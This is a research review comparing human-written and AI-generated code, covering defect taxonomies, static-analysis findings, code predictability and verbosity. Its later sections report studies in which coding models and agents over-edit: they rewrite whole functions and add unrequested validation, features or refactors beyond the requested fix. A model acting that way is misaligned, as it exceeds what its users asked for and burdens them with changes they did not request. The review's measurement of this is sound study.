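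Two annotators also compared the generated code with the human code. They judged the generated code as good or better in 89.5% of cases for readability, 76.5% for conciseness and 94.2% for robustness. The robustness figure should be read with care, because the annotators favoured programs with input checks or exception handling over programs without them, so they could have rated version C above version A.

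### Sorting issues by the correction they need

These taxonomies have different headings because each is based on different cases. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues developed Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) at IBM (*Orthogonal Defect Classification*, 1992). ODC has a fixed set of eight defect types, and the programmer who makes a fix chooses one based only on what has to be done to the code to remove the defect. Setting a variable to the right starting value is "assignment", for example, and adding a missing validation is "checking". For every type, the programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect.

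Chillarege and colleagues argued that programmers know what they have just fixed, but asking them where a product's problems lie only collects opinions. They used information about fixes to guide projects. In one IBM component, the share of "function" defects, which need a formal design change, rose to almost half by the final test period. This was a reason to review the design again rather than do more testing.

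People can apply the types fairly consistently. El Emam and Wieczorek studied an adapted version in code inspections at a German company and found a kappa of 0.66 for one pair of inspectors and 0.82 for another. The developers had trouble telling "data" defects from "assignment" defects, and merging the two raised the lower figure to 0.73. Agreement is much worse on ODC's separate classification of a defect's impact on the customer, where kappas calculated on the blog Shape of Code were only about 0.3 among five raters. Raters can see a fix in the code, but judging a defect's impact on a customer takes knowledge that an outsider may lack.

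Improta and colleagues used ODC to compare human-written and AI-generated code across languages. Each language has its own static analyser (Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C), and the analysers' rules rarely correspond one to one, so they assigned every relevant rule to an ODC type. They began with Python and Java in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) and later added C.

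| ODC type | What the correction changes | Pylint rules | PMD rules | Clang-Tidy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | how a variable gets its value | 46 | 13 | 38 |
| Algorithm | the computation or its control flow | 118 | 88 | 48 |
| Interface | how a function and its callers or libraries interact | 113 | 12 | 61 |
| Checking | validation and error handling | 23 | 26 | 33 |
| Timing/serialization | the order of events and access to shared resources | 1 | 11 | 19 |
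| Function/class/object | how a function or class is organised | 49 | 76 | 59 |

One rule from each language shows how this works:

- **Python:** Pylint's `used-before-assignment` flags code that reads a variable before giving it a value. The programmer has to set the variable earlier, so the type is assignment.
- **Java:** PMD's `CyclomaticComplexity` flags a method with too many branches. Removing the warning means restructuring the control flow, so the type is algorithm.
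- **C:** Clang-Tidy's `bugprone-posix-return` flags code that compares the result of certain system functions with −1, although they report failure with a positive number. The programmer has to match the function's documented behaviour, so the type is interface.

Sorting the rules this way lets researchers test whether generated code has a larger share of checking defects than human code in all three languages, which they couldn't do with the rule names alone. But the tools still aren't equally sensitive. The analysers detect interface defects with 12 rules in Java and 113 in Python, so a gap between the two languages may come from the analysers rather than the code. As with simple metrics, it is safer to compare human and generated code within one language.

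The mapping also departs from the original method, which takes a defect's type from its fix. These defects had not been fixed, so one researcher inferred the type from each rule, two others reviewed the choice, and they discussed any disagreements until they agreed. Some unlike problems therefore share a type. The algorithm type, for example, includes both infinite loops, which are bugs, and excessive branching, which may be harmless. Improta and colleagues also left out the analysers' style and documentation rules, so their defect counts don't measure whether comments are useful or names are clear.

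### Three versions under two taxonomies

The table gives one reasonable classification of versions A, B and C under Tufano's taxonomy and under ODC, and shows how much the choice of taxonomy matters.

| Feature | Tufano and colleagues | ODC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B crash on an empty file | functional correctness: missing edge-case handling | checking (missing) |
| B has an unneeded helper class | maintainability: overengineered solution | function/class/object in the mapping for analysers |
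| B has a comment on every line | documentation: unnecessary comments | documentation in the 1992 scheme, absent from the mapping |
| C returns 0 after any failure | functional correctness: inadequate error handling | checking (incorrect) |

Under ODC, A and C have the same defect type because both need a proper check for bad input. They differ only in whether the check is recorded as missing or incorrect, and the mapping for analysers, which has a single checking category, does not record that difference. Tufano's taxonomy gives A and C different types but places both under functional correctness, along with wrong algorithms and misused libraries. So two studies that agree about the code might still classify C differently, one as a checking problem and the other as a functional bug.

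B's helper class may not even count as a defect in the 1992 scheme, because it neither gives wrong results nor needs a formal design change. But an interviewee who has to maintain the class could reasonably complain about it.

C is hard to place in Abbassi's taxonomy too. The nearest subcategory covers code that lacks exception handling or does not handle a corner case. C has an exception handler and returns a value for an empty file, so a labeller who follows the wording closely might record no issue.

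### What developers notice and what is common

A taxonomy of complaints records what developers notice, which may be neither frequent nor harmful. In Tufano's sources, for example, incorrect algorithms came up 54 times in conversations but only seven times in commits, probably because developers rarely commit code whose whole approach visibly fails. Inadequate error handling came up 12 times in commits but never in interviews. Even trained reviewers notice different things. In El Emam and Wieczorek's inspections, both members of a pair found the same defect less than a quarter of the time.

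The taxonomy covers the types of issue well but is a poor guide to how often they occur. Tufano and colleagues checked 30 conversations without an apology and 30 that had been too long to include. They found more than 128 further issues, all of which fitted existing types.

Abbassi and colleagues' data allow a more direct test. They asked 58 people, mostly students and developers, how often they met each kind of issue and how important it was to address. Across the 16 subcategories with their own ratings, an issue's frequency in the labelled programs has a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often people said they met it, but only 0.31 with how important they rated it. Both figures are rough because they are based on only 16 points, and the comparison is weaker still because most respondents used stronger commercial models than the three in the sample.

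A useless `else` appeared in 17.5% of programs, but respondents rated its importance at 2.59 out of 5. Duplicated code appeared in 2.4% and was rated 3.02, and syntax errors appeared in 1.6% and were rated 3.79. So developers have some sense of which issues are common, but they don't rate the importance of issues in proportion to their frequency.

Static analysers find a very different mix of issues from the one developers complain about. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran analysers on files before and after some 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's signature, and attributed new warnings on the changed lines to the AI. Of the 484,366 issues they found, 89.3% were code smells, whereas maintainability and readability made up only 11.8% of Tufano's cases. Neither figure is the true share, because developers seldom blame Copilot for a code smell in a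 commit message, and analysers miss bugs that depend on what the program is meant to do. For example, an analyser can't tell that a program sorts the options in a poll alphabetically when it should keep their order, as in one of Tufano's commits.

Complaints about code can suggest what to count. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 search rules for wasteful code, based partly on patterns that people criticise on social media, and measured the share of lines that the rules flagged. The rules run on every line of both human and generated code, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone complained about a particular program. It can still miss kinds of waste that no rule covers.

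How often an issue occurs doesn't show how harmful it is. For this reason, Chillarege and colleagues kept severity separate from defect type, and IBM rated severity on a scale of 1 to 4. A fix in Tufano's commits at least shows that a developer thought the issue was worth fixing, but error masking is unlikely to show up in this kind of evidence. A crash like version A's may lead a developer to blame the AI in a commit, but people may never complain about version C because it silently returns 0.

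## Comparisons of human and generated code

A count of issues in generated code means little without a human baseline, because people also write duplicated code and useless `else` branches. Researchers get that baseline in two main ways. In a paired design, they give a model the description of a human-written function and compare the model's version with the original. In a repository design, they find code that developers attribute to AI in real projects and compare it with human code from the same projects. The main paired study found that generated functions are about half as long as human ones, while the main repository study found almost no structural difference between generated and human code.

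### Regenerating 787,562 functions

Improta and colleagues used 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 open-source projects: 285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C. Each function had a docstring, a short description meant for other programmers. They gave each docstring to three models as a prompt, so every human-written function has three generated counterparts.

Two open models, DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion), generated functions in C, Python and Java from the docstring and the signature (the function's name and parameters). The third model, from OpenAI, varied by language. For C, gpt-oss-20B generated functions from the same kind of prompt. For Python and Java, Improta and colleagues reused GPT-3.5 functions from an earlier dataset, HMCorp. The figures for generated code below are averages over the three models.

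| | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, human | 12.76 | 14.09 | 26.41 |
| Lines of code, generated | 6.56 | 7.80 | 11.36 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, human | 4.02 | 3.68 | 5.97 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, generated | 2.47 | 2.22 | 3.29 |
| Deepest nesting, human | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Deepest nesting, generated | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Distinct tokens in all the code, human | 70,542 | 57,356 | 60,120 |
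| Distinct tokens in all the code, generated | 62,060 | 50,325 | 51,388 |

Human-written functions are roughly twice as long as generated ones and have 1.6 to 1.8 times the cyclomatic complexity. Their lengths also vary about three times as much. Among the models, gpt-oss averaged 14.51 lines per function in C, and DeepSeek-Coder averaged 7.05.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, the 2025 version of the study, found differences in the same direction in Python and Java, but the exact figures vary between versions. Qwen's Python functions averaged 4.47 lines in the 2025 version and 7.23 in the 2026 one. Both versions report identical defect counts for Qwen's code, so the code seems to be the same, and the change probably comes from how the researchers extracted and counted the functions.

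Collection size also confounds the vocabulary figures. The human collection contains about twice as much code, and a larger collection nearly always contains more distinct names. The models still used 85% to 88% as many distinct tokens as people did, so their smaller vocabulary alone is poor evidence of the repetitive, template-like code that Improta and colleagues suggest it may indicate.

### What the analysers flagged

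Improta and colleagues then ran a static analyser for each language and sorted the findings by the type of correction needed. The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 34.3% | 45.9% |
| OpenAI model | 38.7% | 35.3% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 46.0% |

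There is no general ranking of people and models here. Qwen has the highest share in Python and the lowest in Java.

The kinds of finding differ more clearly. In human Python, 47% of the findings come from one rule, which flags code outside a class that uses the class's internal members. Developers often do this on purpose in their own projects. Without that rule, the human total falls from 429,247 findings to about 227,000, much closer to GPT-3.5's 185,110. In human Java, nearly half of the findings concern the computation or its control flow, and two of the most common rules flag high cyclomatic or Cognitive Complexity, which long functions reach more easily.

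The typical finding in generated code is an unused function parameter. Unused parameters account for 7.8% of the findings in human-written C, 11.8% in gpt-oss's C, 22.1% in Qwen's and 31.5% in DeepSeek-Coder's. DeepSeek-Coder also wrote many near-empty classes, with 64,279 findings in its Python code for classes that have too few public methods. These classes resemble the unneeded helper class in version B of the mean-of-a-file program.

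The prompts may have caused part of this pattern. A model that must follow a given signature has to keep parameters that the docstring never explains. GPT-3.5 seems to have chosen its own signatures, because its prompts in HMCorp were based on the docstring. Its Python functions have fewer parameters than the human ones (1.66 on average, compared with 2.32) and longer names. It left about 33,000 Python parameters unused, compared with 112,000 for DeepSeek-Coder and 213,000 for Qwen, which both received the human signature.

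The most common finding in human C also depends largely on the signature. It is a warning about neighbouring parameters of the same type, which a caller could swap by mistake. This rule produces 96.2% of the interface findings in human C and 94.1% of those in gpt-oss's C. The human author chose the parameters in both cases, so these findings are weak evidence about the model.

Length also affects the totals. Human C functions have 0.80 findings each and gpt-oss's have 0.68, but a rough division by lines of code gives about 30 findings per 1,000 lines for human code and 47 for gpt-oss's. Neither measure is clearly fairer, because a warning about parameters doesn't become more likely as a function's body gets longer.

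### How predictable the code is

Improta and colleagues also measured the naturalness of each author's code with n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a token by counting what followed the previous n − 1 tokens in the training code. With n = 3, the model gives `in` a high probability after `for i` if `in` usually followed those two tokens in the training code. N-gram models are far weaker than modern language models, but each one can be trained on a single author's code, whereas a large model was probably already trained on much of the code it would have to score.

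The study removed the comments, trained an n-gram model on 90% of one author's functions and measured its cross-entropy, the average surprisal per token in bits, on the remaining 10%. It did this for ten different splits and every n from 2 to 10. Predictions stopped improving at about n = 6. At that point, DeepSeek-Coder's code was the most predictable in every language, with 4.31 bits per token in Python. GPT-3.5's Python was less predictable than human Python, with 5.26 bits per token compared with 5.06.

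Much of that surprise comes from names, so the study next replaced every name and literal value with a label for its role, which turns `total = sum(numbers)` into something like `VARIABLE = FUNCTION(VARIABLE)`. With only the arrangement of the code left to predict, human code became the least predictable in all three languages. GPT-3.5's varied names had made the regular structure of its code harder to see. In Python, with n = 10, human code needed about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder.

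To see whether the code-generating models share a style, the researchers restored the names and tested each n-gram model on code from the other sources. They measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens. A model trained on human Python has a perplexity of about 33 on other human Python, while models trained on generated Python reach 88 or 89. The penalty is much smaller for models trained on human code and tested on generated code.

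Finally, they turned these results into a distance between any two authors A and B:

d(A, B) = ½ [ (H(A→B) − H(A→A)) + (H(B→A) − H(B→B)) ]

Here H(A→B) is the cross-entropy of A's n-gram model on B's code. The distance is the average number of extra bits per token needed to predict someone else's code instead of one's own. A clustering procedure joined the two closest authors, then kept joining the closest groups. In every language, it grouped the three models together before joining any of them with the human code.

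The result is good evidence that these models write more like each other than like the human collection. It is weaker evidence that a model is more repetitive than a person, because the "human author" combines many developers from thousands of projects, each with different habits. One developer's code might be as predictable as one model's. Short functions may also contribute to the result, since signatures and `return` lines look much the same once names are removed, and they make up a larger part of a short function.

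After adjusting for length, less predictable human code had very slightly more findings (correlations of 0.05 to 0.06). In Python, the relationship reversed for DeepSeek-Coder (−0.18) and Qwen (−0.14), so their more predictable code tended to have more findings. The most predictable output from these two models was often boilerplate that triggered the same few rules.

### Whether the short functions do the whole job

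Improta and colleagues did not run the generated functions, because doing so would have required tests for almost 800,000 functions from arbitrary projects, and those tests don't exist. They cite the models' published scores on benchmarks such as HumanEval as evidence that the models can generally write working code, but they don't claim that these particular functions are correct. The lines missing from the generated functions could therefore be redundant code that the models avoided or functionality that they left out.

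The prompts make missing functionality likely. The docstrings were nearly the whole specification, and they average only about 25 tokens in Python and Java and 39 in C. The original developers knew the rest of the project and may have revised their functions after bug reports. If a docstring asks only for the mean of the numbers in a file, the three lines of version A satisfy it, even if the original function has ten more lines for empty files and bad values. The unused parameters fit this explanation, since the original author presumably added most of them for a reason.

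DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python prompts, and 15.5% of its Java outputs were empty or invalid. Qwen's C outputs were empty or invalid in 16.2% of cases.

Improta and colleagues also limited each output to 512 tokens. In the 2025 version of the study, human functions averaged about 11 tokens per line in Python and 9 in Java, so the limit is roughly 46 lines of Python or 57 of Java. Few functions in those languages are that long. The limit may have mattered more in C, where human functions average 26 lines with a standard deviation of 25. A function that is cut off usually can't be parsed, and the researchers excluded unparseable functions from the length comparison, so the limit removes long functions instead of just shortening them. Even so, the limit can't explain averages as low as 7 or 8 lines.

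The choice of models matters more, because GPT-3.5's functions date from April 2023 and the other models are well behind current ones. Improta and colleagues gave 1,000 of the Python tasks and 1,000 of the Java tasks to gpt-oss-20B, which wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5 in both languages.

### Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks

A small trial suggests that the length gap may be largely limited to older models. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 200 tasks in each of three languages. Its functions averaged 98.7% of the length of the human-written ones in Python, 94.9% in Java and 78.7% in C.

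| Tasks with at least one finding | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.0% | 57.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.0% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Across all 600 tasks, Claude's code had 933 findings and the human code had 947, with a similar mix of types. The near-empty classes no longer appeared. The clearest remaining difference was in security, where an analyser flagged Claude's code on 30.2% of tasks and human code on 22.7%.

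However, the tasks are not typical, because they come from CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks from the same collection. A task qualified only if at least two of the older models had written something substantial for it and had three or more findings each, with a type of finding in common. Claude also worked without the earlier constraints on output. Without the older models' average lengths on the same 600 tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of the newer model from that of the selection. Nobody ran Claude's functions either, so a function as long as the human original may still behave differently.

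### Code that developers attribute to AI

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied code that people had accepted into their projects. They searched GitHub up to the end of 2025 for comments, such as "generated by ChatGPT", that mention one of 11 AI tools. They then used written rules and a language model to remove comments that mentioned a tool for some other reason, which left 19,816 files.

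A comment may cover a whole file or only one function, so a program used each comment's position to infer which code it described. In a manual check, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files selected this way were AI-attributed.

For each piece of AI-attributed code, Mao and colleagues looked for up to two human-written controls in the same project and language, preferably from the same folder or one nearby. The controls had to predate the project's first known AI commit and come from a period when the project's size was stable. They also had to be within 20% of the AI code's length, with looser limits for very short pieces and for cases without a close match. This produced controls for 36,855 functions and other small units and for 7,471 whole files.

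The study compared the two groups on 77 metrics. Many differences were statistically significant, as even tiny ones are in a sample this large, but almost all were small. Their size was measured with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. One of the larger differences was in C++, where human-written classes had deeper chains of inheritance (d = 0.22). For Python classes, the differences ranged from 0.06 to 0.13, and for Java classes, none were significant.

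Because the human and AI-attributed functions are matched by length, the lack of a length gap between them is uninformative. If a model writes 30 lines for a job that a person would do in 15, matching compares its code with a human function of about 30 lines that does a different job. Matching does reduce the size confound in the other metrics, so it helps show whether AI-attributed code is unusual for its length, but it can't show whether the code is longer or shorter than its task requires.

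People may also have changed the code before or after adding it. Mao and colleagues think that developers refine AI suggestions until they fit the surrounding project, and developers can discard the worst suggestions. Existing code can also strongly influence what a model writes. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to solve programming puzzles in Python and measured how similar the wording of each solution was to a human one, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. Solutions written from scratch averaged 0.21 to 0.27, depending on the model. When the prompt included the human solution and asked the model to revise it, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.85. A model working in an existing project is somewhere between these two situations.

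Mislabelled code narrows the gap a little further, since about one in eight of the "AI" functions may not be AI-written. Developers who credit an AI tool in a comment also may not be typical of those who use one.

The static analyser CodeQL raised fewer alerts on the AI-attributed code, 10.04 per 1,000 lines compared with 13.56 for the controls. Unused or ineffective code was the main cause of alerts in both groups.

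AI-attributed code differed from the controls more in its history than in its structure. Commits containing it touched fewer files and lines, but had more follow-up edits, from more people, over the next 30 and 90 days. Another developer took over the code after an average of 28.28 days, compared with 11.23 for the controls. Every control comes from an earlier stage of its project, so a change in how the team worked could produce the same pattern.

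### Two studies that favoured generated code

Two studies from 2025, both using programming puzzles, favoured the models. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) ran the static analyser SonarQube on Python solutions by people and by GPT-4o. GPT-4o worked from the question alone, with sample solutions in the prompt, and after extra training on 240 solved questions. The researchers concluded that generated code has far fewer bugs than human code.

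The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. For introductory questions, they are 89.1% for human code, 7.8% for GPT-4o with the question alone, 3.1% with samples and 0% after extra training. The percentages add up to 100% at each of the three levels of difficulty, so they are shares of all the bugs found, not the rate of bugs in each group. A group with more programs will tend to have a larger share, and the source dataset contains several human solutions per question, while the specially trained model had only 480 test questions. The bugs were also few. The percentages fit totals as small as 64, 362 and 73 for the three levels. GPT-4o with the question alone also had about half of the code smells found in the introductory programs, more than twice the human share.

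Santa Molison and colleagues also ran 15 programs from each group. All 15 human programs passed, as did 13 of those generated with sample solutions, 8 of those generated from the question alone and 7 of those from the specially trained model. The samples were human solutions to the same question, which probably explains why the programs generated with them did so well. The specially trained model's code had the cleanest SonarQube results but failed most often, and an analyser has less to flag in an incomplete program.

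Xu and colleagues had 11 models solve 200 puzzles from the contest site Codeforces 32 times each, and compared the results with human submissions from before 2020. The models' code mostly had a higher Maintainability Index, which favours short code. They also report that it has fewer bugs, but nobody counted bugs. The number is an estimate from Halstead's metrics:

B = E^(2/3) / 3000, where E = difficulty × volume

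For the `mean_in_range` function discussed earlier, which has a volume of 173.9 and a difficulty of 16.6, the formula gives about 0.07 bugs. If the last line returned `count / total` instead of `total / count`, the function would be wrong, but the estimate would still be 0.07 because the tokens are the same.

In C and C++, every model except Gemma 3 wrote code with lower cyclomatic complexity than the human submissions. In Python, every model's code was more complex than the human code, the opposite of what Improta and colleagues found. The human baselines may explain this difference. Functions in open-source projects have to work with the rest of the project and have often grown over the years, whereas a contest entry only has to pass the site's tests once and is often written in a hurry. A model's code can therefore seem concise next to project code and elaborate next to contest code, even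 if its style is the same.

### What each design can detect

The paired design is better for testing whether a model writes more or less code than a person for a given request, because it holds the request constant and lets length vary. However, the request may leave out some of what the human-written function does. The repository design shows what AI-attributed code is like once people have accepted it, but it holds length constant and compares code written for different tasks.

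The choice of denominator can also reverse a result. In Improta and colleagues' study, serious security findings were more common in generated code than in human code for Python and Java, but less common for C. Mao and colleagues found the opposite in all three languages. The C results conflict partly because Improta and colleagues counted findings over equal numbers of functions, while Mao and colleagues counted them per 1,000 lines. Human C functions are more than twice as long as generated ones, so a rough conversion of Improta and colleagues' counts to a per-line rate removes Qwen's advantage over human code. DeepSeek-Coder then has a much higher rate than human code, while gpt-oss still has a lower one.

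| Study | Design | Models | What was held fixed | Direction of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues, main study | Paired, functions regenerated from docstrings | GPT-3.5, gpt-oss-20B, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder | Docstring, and usually the signature | Generated code about half as long, with fewer branches; findings vary by model and language |
| Improta and colleagues, trial | Paired, 600 issue-prone tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Docstring and signature | Close to human length in Python and Java, shorter in C; similar number of findings |
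| Mao and colleagues | Repository, code that comments attribute to AI | 11 tools, mainly ChatGPT | Project, language and approximate length | Very small structural differences; fewer alerts per 1,000 lines in AI-attributed code |
| Santa Molison and colleagues | Puzzle solutions, Python | GPT-4o | Set of puzzles, but not the number of programs | Fewer bugs reported in generated code, but many of the programs tested failed |
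| Xu and colleagues | Puzzle solutions, Python and C/C++ | 11 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini | Puzzle | Mostly higher Maintainability Index; more complex than human code in Python, mostly less complex in C/C++ |

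## Verbosity

People use "verbosity" to mean length (more lines than another solution), redundancy (lines that could be removed without changing what the program does), or excess scope (features that nobody asked for). The finding that human-written functions were about twice as long as generated ones concerned only length.

### Length, redundancy and excess scope

Each can occur without the others. The nine-line `mean_in_range` function discussed earlier is three times as long as the compact version, but removing any of its lines would break it or change the result, and it has no extra features. Two small changes to the compact version give the other cases:

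```python
def mean_in_range(values, top):       # redundancy
    kept = []
    kept = [v for v in values if 0 <= v <= top]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)

def mean_in_range(values, top):       # excess scope
    kept = [v for v in values if 0 <= v <= top]
    return round(sum(kept) / len(kept), 2)
```

In the upper function, `kept = []` has no effect because the next line replaces the empty list. Even with this redundant line, the function has four lines, less than half as many as the nine-line one. The lower function rounds the mean to two decimal places, although nobody asked for this. It is no longer than the compact version and every line is needed, but the rounding could cause problems if another part of the program compares the mean with an exact limit.

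Excess scope can be hard to tell from necessary side work, since a fix in one function may require changes to the code that calls it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) accepts only side work that is strictly necessary. Its rubric allows an agent to add a missing import or update calls that the requested change breaks, but not to refactor or rename things beyond the fix. The makers of coding tools seem to expect this problem. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, found that nearly all of them include instructions not to go beyond the request. Claude Code's instructions include "Don't add features, refactor code, or make 'improvements' beyond what was asked".

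Two studies measured verbosity in the text that accompanies code, which is separate from the verbosity of the code itself. A chatbot can surround three lines of code with a page of explanation, and a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it starts the program. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) found redundant material, such as alternative solutions, in 65.7% of models' answers to questions about the languages engineers use to design chips, compared with 4.4% of accepted human answers. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) measured the verbosity of reasoning in words per step and found that its relationship with success varied from model to model.

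### The redundancy ratio

Orlanski and colleagues measure redundancy with a ratio, which they call verbosity:

redundancy ratio = lines that are flagged as wasteful, duplicated or both / all lines of code

A line is flagged if it matches any of 137 hand-written rules, and duplicated if it belongs to a block whose structure appears elsewhere in the code. Lines in both groups count once. Suppose a program has 200 lines, of which 30 are flagged and 50 are duplicated, with 10 in both groups. It has 30 + 50 − 10 = 70 redundant lines, so the ratio of redundant lines to total lines is 70/200 = 0.35.

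The ratio is a share of the program's lines, so it doesn't rise with length. Adding 200 useful lines to this program would halve the ratio to 0.175 without removing any waste. A ratio of 0.35 also doesn't mean that a programmer could delete 35% of the lines. If the 50 duplicated lines are two copies of one 25-line block, merging them still leaves one copy and the calls to it.

The rules also depend on opinions about what counts as waste. Orlanski and colleagues drew on complaints on social media, verbose code they had seen and general advice on good practice. As an example, they criticise a fragment of an agent's code search program for building a list with a comprehension instead of `filter`, checking for empty lists and creating variables that it uses only once. But many Python programmers prefer comprehensions to `filter`, and a good name for an intermediate result can help the reader.

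Only one of the two checks for empty lists is redundant. It skips adding search results to a list when there are none, but adding an empty list changes nothing. The other check skips a file when no search rule applies to its language. Without it, the program would open and read the file unnecessarily, and might fail if it couldn't decode the text.

Other researchers would use a different list. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), for instance, includes meaningless blank lines, which most line counts ignore. A redundancy ratio is therefore most useful for comparing programs under the same rules, though prompts can still affect the comparison. When Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a list of wasteful patterns to avoid, the ratio fell by 28% to 36%, but that list may partly overlap with the patterns the rules detect.

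### Line counts for the same tasks

The best-known comparison of code length between models comes from Sonar, a vendor of static analysers. In 2025 it ran its analyser, SonarQube, on six models' solutions to over 4,400 Java programming assignments. The line counts below come from Sarkar's *Diving into the 3 traits that define your LLM’s coding personality* and Sonar's *3 LLM coding flaws all leaders need to know* (2025). The per-task figures assume 4,442 tasks for each model.

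| Model | Lines of code | Lines per task | Cognitive Complexity | Complexity per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-8B | 120,288 | 27 | 13,965 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 370,816 | 83 | 47,649 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 | 490,010 | 110 | 111,133 | 22.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 3.1 times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B for the same tasks. Its code was 3.4 times as complex in total, but nearly all of that difference comes from its length. GPT-5's code was about twice as complex per line as the other two models' code. Sonar describes the gap between GPT-5 and OpenCoder-8B as threefold in both volume and complexity, but by its own figures GPT-5 wrote about 4.1 times as many lines, with about 8 times the total complexity.

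These counts are a poor measure of redundancy. OpenCoder-8B wrote the least code of any model in the study, yet over 42% of its code smells were dead, unused or redundant code. The counts also don't measure how much of the extra length was useful. Sonar thinks stronger models write more because they add safeguards and handle edge cases. OpenCoder-8B performed worse on the tasks, and its code may be shorter partly because it left out things the tasks required.

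Sonar also has a commercial interest in showing that generated code needs analysis. This is a stronger reason to doubt its interpretations, such as the claim that more ambitious code is "inherently more fragile", than to doubt its line counts, which are simple to produce. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Edits larger than the fix

Evidence on newer models comes mainly from edits to existing code, where it is easier to establish how much change a task needs. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions with known solutions, put one or two small bugs in each and asked models to repair them. Undoing the bugs is a known minimal fix, and in half of the tasks it changes a single token. The measure of over-editing is

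excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the buggy function, M is the model's repair and G is the original function. The distance d is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. If a 100-token function needs one replacement and the model makes 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The average for passing repairs, across 50 combinations of model and settings, was 0.195.

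Some edits were far larger. In one task, changing a single line is enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation and code to resample a curve. Among the models that passed on all five attempts at this task, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task alone can't explain the size of the edits.

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to label 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. It labelled 64.2% as adding broad validation or fallbacks, 63.2% as rewriting the whole solution, 34.7% as changing the function's outputs or side effects, and 23.6% as adding features such as plotting. A rewrite may only make the code longer, but the other changes mostly go beyond what the repair required. A person also checked 100 large edits. Of those that could be decided, 82.3% contained unnecessary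 changes and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed by 2.3 percentage points. Since the models can make smaller edits when asked, much of the over-editing seems to come from how they interpret a request to fix code.

On real projects, researchers usually compare an agent's patch with the developers' patch. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, divided the length of the agent's patch by that of the developers' after removing new files, tests and non-Python files from both. Every model wrote patches more than 1.5 times as long as the developers' in over 15% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved, and newer models tended to have higher ratios. However, averaging ratios exaggerates the gap. If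 one patch is twice as long as the developers' and another is half as long, the average ratio is 1.25, even though the two differences cancel out proportionally.

Two LLM judges assessed why the longer patches were long. Both cited wordy implementation in around 60% of cases and excess scope in 50% to 65%. These shares are probably too high, because the judges were prompted to assume that the developers' patch was optimal and to give at least one reason.

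Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined what the extra lines contain, using 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Developers' patches there average 13.3 lines, according to *SWE-Touch* (2026), so the difference is very roughly 18 lines. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), and 21% were code. Outside test files, agents changed 1.09 times as many lines as developers, and for code alone the ratio was 0.86.

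To find unneeded code, Goel and colleagues undid one block of each patch at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this standard, on average about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. On a check that also looked at behaviour the tests don't cover, agents did worse than developers by 4.5 percentage points. But that check also counts a block as needed if it has the same effect as the developers' patch, which favours developers almost by construction. It is therefore unclear from these results whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

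Of the unneeded blocks examined further, 89% affected behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on some inputs. These blocks either did more than the task required or added useful behaviour that the tests didn't cover. The other 11% were inert guards or duplicate checks, which are redundant in the strict sense.

Verbosity also depends on the type of task. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of much larger tasks, code made up 58% of the extra edits, and about a fifth of both agents' and developers' code blocks were unneeded. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote larger patches than the reference on FeatBench and smaller ones on FeatureBench, although both benchmarks test new features, so a single size ratio describes a model poorly.

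### Possible causes in training

Goel and colleagues traced each unneeded code block to the step that produced it and found that 83% came from writing the fix and only 4% from debugging. Agents forgetting to remove debugging code therefore explains little of the excess, which makes it more plausible that they learn to write unneeded code in training.

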